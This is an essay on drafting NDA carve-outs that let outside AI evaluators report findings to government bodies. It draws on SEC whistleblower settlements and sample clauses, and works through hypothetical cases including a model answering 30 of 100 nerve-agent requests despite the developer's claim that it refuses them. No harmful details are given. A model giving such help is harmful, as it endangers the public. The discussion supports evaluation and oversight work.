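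Some sample clauses treat compelled disclosure this way. Robin AI's *Exclusion* lists information that a law or court order requires the recipient to disclose alongside information that is already public, and lifts secrecy and non-use for both. A similar exclusion for voluntary reports might read:

> Confidential Information does not include information that the evaluator reports to a government agency.

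The lawyer Victoria Lee (2015) thinks even a carve-out for compelled disclosure doesn't belong in the definition, because the information would stop being confidential once the recipient disclosed it. Under the wording above, an evaluator could send an agency the full transcripts of finding A and then give them to a newspaper or a rival developer. A careful company would not sign that, and the public has no reason to want it to.

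The wording may also fail to protect the act of reporting. Information stops being confidential under the definition only when the evaluator reports it, so the company can argue that it was still confidential when the evaluator sent it. Adding "or intends to report" would solve this, but then an evaluator could remove any information from the definition just by intending to report it.

Nor would the exclusion get around an approval rule that also covers information that isn't confidential, such as the one in OpenAI's supplier form.

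### Outside the definition

Lee would make legally required disclosure a permitted disclosure, so that the information stays confidential after the recipient discloses it. Morgan Lewis' *Cracks in the Confidentiality Exception Boilerplate* (2021) gives a related reason for attaching exceptions to the duties instead of the definition. Information the recipient obtained independently may still be little known, and its owner may still be able to protect it as a trade secret. Terms.Law's *Permitted Disclosures* also puts whistleblower immunity under permitted disclosures, and keeps the recipient's duties in force for the information disclosed.

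This suits reports to regulators because whether they are acceptable depends on who receives them. For example, a transcript that shows how to make a nerve agent is useful to a government chemist but would be dangerous if it were posted on a website.

But Lee's sample wording would not help with finding E. It covers only disclosures that an order or a law requires, and the recipient must first warn the company so that it can try to prevent them. The hedge fund manager D. E. Shaw used a similar exception in its employment agreements until 2019. Its definition of confidential information included anything an employee learned at work that could be expected to harm the firm if outsiders knew it, which would cover most evidence of wrongdoing. The SEC found in *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023) that the agreements broke Rule 21F-17 because they had no exception for voluntary reports.

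In 2017, D. E. Shaw emailed all its employees that no agreement stopped them from going to regulators, and it put similar wording in its policies. It added a carve-out to its employment agreements in 2019. But until June 2023, it still required some departing employees to declare that they had filed no complaints with any government agency before it would pay them sums that sometimes reached millions of dollars. The SEC fined the firm $10 million.

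The 2019 carve-out was a permitted disclosure that relaxed one numbered subsection of one agreement, so it did not affect the declaration in a separate document. An override clause can cover both documents if it opens with "Nothing in this or any other agreement" rather than "Nothing in this agreement". An evaluator may well sign several documents with the same developer, such as a master contract, an NDA and terms for using the developer's offices.

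The law firm Troutman Pepper (2023) lists a carve-out for contact with government agencies first among its ten tips for complying with the rule. Companies that settled with the SEC have adopted several versions. The SEC's *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015) and *In the Matter of BlueLinx Holdings Inc* (2016) reproduce two of them, and National Law Review quotes one from the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev.

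| Company | What a person may report | To whom | Are documents mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR | Possible violations of federal law, and anything else that federal whistleblower law protects | Any governmental agency or entity, including Congress and inspectors general | No |
| BlueLinx | No limit on subject | Any federal, state or local agency or commission | Yes |
| D. E. Shaw (2019) | Possible violations of law | Any regulator, or any national, federal, state or local agency | Yes, unless a law or privilege protects them |
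| Anheuser-Busch InBev | Possible violations of law | A governmental agency or entity | No |

All four carve-outs let the person report without telling the company. They differ most in what the person may report. Dangerous help from a model may not violate any law, so only BlueLinx's wording clearly covers finding A. KBR's wording covers finding E if the company's statement broke federal law, but probably not if it broke only California law.

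None of the four was written for an outside evaluator. An override clause that borrows from them and fills the gaps might read:

> No term in this or any other agreement with the company, including those on approval, return of materials or disparagement, prevents the evaluator, its staff or its subcontractors from reporting a possible violation of law to any government body. They may also report what they reasonably believe is a serious danger to the public to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK AI Security Institute or the EU AI Office. They may provide documents and keep the copies they need to support a report. They do not need to notify the company or get its approval. They must still keep the information confidential from everyone else.

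The last sentence addresses a concern in National Law Review's *SEC Enforcement Action Finds Confidentiality and Waiver Provisions in Severance Agreement Violate* (2016), which advises companies to draft the carve-out so that confidentiality clauses keep their other legitimate uses. A sample clause on Law Insider similarly lets the signer share documents with agencies without giving notice, but still requires reasonable precautions against other unauthorised disclosure.

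### Splitting the carve-out

An override clause has one serious drawback. If the agency ignores the report, the evaluator still can't tell anybody else. Those who would split the carve-out can answer that a company has no legitimate interest in hiding that it broke the law, from officials or from the public. They would keep the override clause and add an exclusion for that subject:

> Confidential Information does not include evidence that the company has broken the law.

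Some case law supports this. Ken Adams's *Whistleblowers and Confidentiality Agreements* quotes two decisions. In *Chambers v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1995), a federal court in New York said that agreements to hide facts about "alleged or potential violations" of federal law are against public policy. *In re JDS Uniphase* (2002), a California decision, is narrower. The court objected to agreements that stop former employees from helping to investigate wrongdoing, but only to the extent that the wrongdoing has nothing to do with trade secrets or other confidential business information.

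Tech Worker Handbook's *Non-Disclosure Agreements (NDAs)* goes much further, telling workers that an NDA doesn't bind them if the information relates to a crime or is manifestly in the public interest. That is unsafe advice for an American evaluator. Cafasso believed she was exposing fraud, but still lost when she relied on public policy to excuse copying her employer's files.

Illegality is also hard to write into a definition. With finding E, the evaluator knows that its results contradict the company's statement, but not why. The company may have tested another version of the model, or corrected its statement later. If the evaluator publishes and a court then finds that the company broke no law, the evaluator will have published confidential information. Changing the wording to "may have broken the law" would protect the evaluator, but it would also let evaluators publish almost anything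 they were willing to call suspicious. Neither wording helps with finding A if there is no law for the company to break.

A better approach would exclude the evaluator's own results from the definition, as the redrafted clause does, and leave reports to officials to the override. The evaluator can then publish its results on the dates in the redraft, without the hazardous details, and doesn't have to guess first what a court would consider illegal. If the company's statement is public, readers can see the contradiction. If the company made the statement privately, the evaluator can't publish it, but the regulator already has a copy.

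### Finding E, step by step

Suppose a company has told a federal agency in writing that its new model refuses nearly all requests for help with nerve agents. In an outside evaluator's tests, the model answered 30 of 100 such requests. The evaluation ended last month. The evaluator still has its transcripts, a copy of the company's statement, and a letter from the company asking it to delete both.

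Robin AI's wording and Lee's would both require the evaluator to tell the company about a compelled disclosure, and a drafter who copied either for voluntary reports would copy that notice rule too. BlueLinx's severance agreements had such a rule, and the SEC objected that it forced former employees to choose between identifying themselves as whistleblowers and risking their severance pay. That objection is a little weaker for an evaluator, because if only one organisation tested the model, the company will guess who reported it. But notice would also give the company time to ask a court for an injunction. Under the override clause, the evaluator can go straight to the agency, though it may prefer to ask the company for an explanation first, since the statement could be an honest mistake.

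The agency will want the transcripts, because the company could easily dispute a bare figure of 30 out of 100. The override clause lets the evaluator send them and keep copies. None of the four wordings in the table mentions keeping documents. This matters more to an evaluator whose contract requires it to delete its files than to an employee who reports while still at work. Under the exclusion, the evaluator would have to report before the deletion deadline, because the files count as confidential information until it does. The company can fairly object to a nonprofit keeping sensitive transcripts on its computers for years, so the contract could have the evaluator's lawyer hold them.

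D. E. Shaw's wording includes an exception for privileged documents. If an AI company's lawyers commissioned the evaluation, the company might claim that legal privilege covers the results. An evaluator that accepts such an exception should ask the company to agree that the exception doesn't cover the evaluator's own work.

An exception for disclosures "required by law" would probably not apply to an evaluator who reports voluntarily, because nobody has ordered the disclosure. All three model wordings cover voluntary reports, though the exclusion has its timing problem.

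**Approval.** Under KBR's replacement wording, employees don't need the legal department's authorisation to make a report. The override clause likewise exempts the report from the approval rule. It also makes the report an authorised disclosure, so the report shouldn't trigger a duty to notify the company of unauthorised ones, such as the 48-hour rule in OpenAI's security measures for suppliers.

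A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism whether or not the criticism reveals a secret, so changing the definition of confidential information has no effect on it. NeuStar, a technology company, used one in its severance agreements. According to the SEC's *Company Violated Rule Aimed at Protecting Potential Whistleblowers* (2016), the clause barred former employees from any communication with regulators that "disparages, denigrates, maligns or impugns" the company, and it impeded at least one of them from going to the SEC. WilmerHale's *SEC Settles Two More Whistleblower Protection Cases* (2017) shows that the clause had exceptions for what NeuStar authorised in writing and what the law required, but the SEC still found a violation, and NeuStar paid $180,000 to settle. OpenAI's published excerpts contain no non-disparagement clause, but an evaluator whose contract has one would breach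 it by telling the agency that the company's statement was wrong.

The override clause therefore lets the evaluator give all the evidence to the agency but none to the press. The split adds a right to publish whatever it excludes from the definition. If that is evidence of illegality, the evaluator risks being wrong about the law, a risk that disappears if the exclusion covers the evaluator's own results instead. The exclusion on its own invites a lawsuit over the first report, and if the evaluator wins, anyone may read the transcripts, including the answers about nerve agents.

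### Finding A and the government testing institutes

Finding A must be reported to someone who understands the danger, and that may not be a regulator. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models but don't regulate them, so a carve-out for reports to "regulators" could exclude reports to either one.

A longer list of government bodies can still leave some out. BlueLinx's "federal, state or local" agencies would probably exclude the British institute. D. E. Shaw's list adds "national" agencies, which should cover the institute. The EU's AI Office belongs to the European Commission, which is not national, federal, state or local. The simplest solution is to name the bodies in the contract and include any successor if a government renames or replaces one.

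The three model wordings give different results here. Under the exclusion, a report to one of the institutes would lift confidentiality from the hazardous transcripts for everyone. The exclusion for evidence of illegality doesn't apply, because the company may have broken no law. The second sentence of the override covers the report, because it requires a serious danger but no breach.

The company may worry that its secrets will reach foreign officials or be released through a freedom-of-information request. But developers already give some of these bodies access to models before release, as OpenAI did with o3 for the British and American institutes. A company could start by limiting the carve-out to the bodies it already works with. It could also ask the evaluator to use a secure channel and mark the report confidential.

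Notice should work differently for A than for E. Only the company can restrict the model or repair its safeguards, so it needs to hear about the danger at once. A contract could reasonably require the evaluator to tell the company about a dangerous capability on the same day it tells an institute, but it shouldn't require the evaluator to tell the company first or wait for a reply.

### Whose reports the clause protects

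The SEC's settlements were mostly about employees, and the replacement wordings refer to "Employee" or "I". If a developer copied one into its contract with a nonprofit, "Employee" would cover neither the nonprofit nor its staff, who are not the developer's employees. The override clause therefore names the organisation, its staff and its subcontractors.

Naming the staff separately matters if they disagree with their managers. A nonprofit that depends on the developer's goodwill may decide not to report finding E, while the researcher who ran the tests thinks the nonprofit must report it. The developer's clause would stop the developer from suing the researcher for breach of contract. But the researcher also owes a duty of secrecy to the nonprofit, and the developer can't waive that duty. So the nonprofit has to put the same override clause in its contracts with employees and subcontractors.

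US agencies have already applied this idea to people who aren't a company's employees. The GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) describes a 2024 policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on franchisees, who run their own businesses under another company's brand. The FTC said that contract terms barring them from reporting possible violations to the government are unfair and unenforceable. In 2023, FTC staff named suppliers among the people the agency needs to speak to, and argued that contracts impeding its investigations are unenforceable. An evaluator could cite both positions if a developer had deceived consumers about a model's safety, though neither is a court ruling.

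The Justice Department's *Whistleblower Protection in General Non-Disclosure Agreement*, part of its rules on contractors' employees, directs contracting officers to ensure that any general NDA the department requires a covered individual to sign contains a set whistleblower provision. AI developers could likewise adopt standard wording so that evaluators don't have to negotiate it each time.

The company can waive only its own rights, so the override clause can't protect the evaluator from objections by a customer whose data appeared in the transcripts or by a government whose secrecy laws applied.

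### Is the clause redundant?

Adams doubts that drafting can help much. When he updated the guidance for his template, he decided only to warn users that a confidentiality agreement might not stop an employee from blowing the whistle, because the issue "isn't something you can draft around". If a statute already makes the restriction unenforceable, a carve-out gives the employee no new right. A list of protected reports can also go out of date, and a reader may wrongly assume that whatever it omits is forbidden.

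That is a reasonable view of an employee who reports securities fraud to the SEC, but the agreements such employees have signed still deter some of them, even though the law protects their reports. According to National Law Review, a former Anheuser-Busch InBev employee stopped talking to the SEC for fear of a clause that set the damages for a breach in advance. The SEC said that a former D. E. Shaw employee also hesitated because of the firm's agreements.

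GAO's finding that broad NDAs deter reports comes from interviews with specialists at only six organisations, which GAO chose partly through referrals. The finding is informed opinion, not a measure of how many people stay silent. Two of the specialists also mentioned the cost of asking a lawyer what an NDA allows. A clear clause saves a ten-person nonprofit some of that expense.

Evaluators have a stronger reply to Adams, because existing statutes often don't protect them against the developer. The clause may be their only protection from a lawsuit for breach of contract if they report finding A to an American agency.

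A carve-out does this only if it grants permission rather than merely preserving existing rights. In 2013 BlueLinx added a clause that let departing employees file charges with agencies "if applicable law requires that Employee be permitted to do so". That clause would not help a researcher whom no statute covers. BlueLinx also kept its notice rule and made employees give up any whistleblower award, and the SEC objected to both.

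Companies still make employees waive whistleblower awards. Foot Locker's separation agreements, for example, let departing employees take part in government investigations but required them to give up any award. Ervine (2026), in *SEC Enforcement*, reports that about 148 people signed and that the company agreed in May 2026 to pay $148,000. In *In re Foot Locker* (2026), the SEC found a violation even though it knew of nobody whom the waiver had kept from reporting. Ervine quotes a law firm's view that the current SEC may bring fewer of these cases but will still pursue clear ones. A developer therefore has its own reason to include a carve-out for securities reports, and extending it to safety reports would take only a few more lines.

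The evaluator should also ask for permission to publish the carve-out, since a contract like OpenAI's supplier form would otherwise keep it secret. Publishing that one paragraph would show readers of the evaluator's report that its staff were free to report concerns to the government, without revealing anything about the model.
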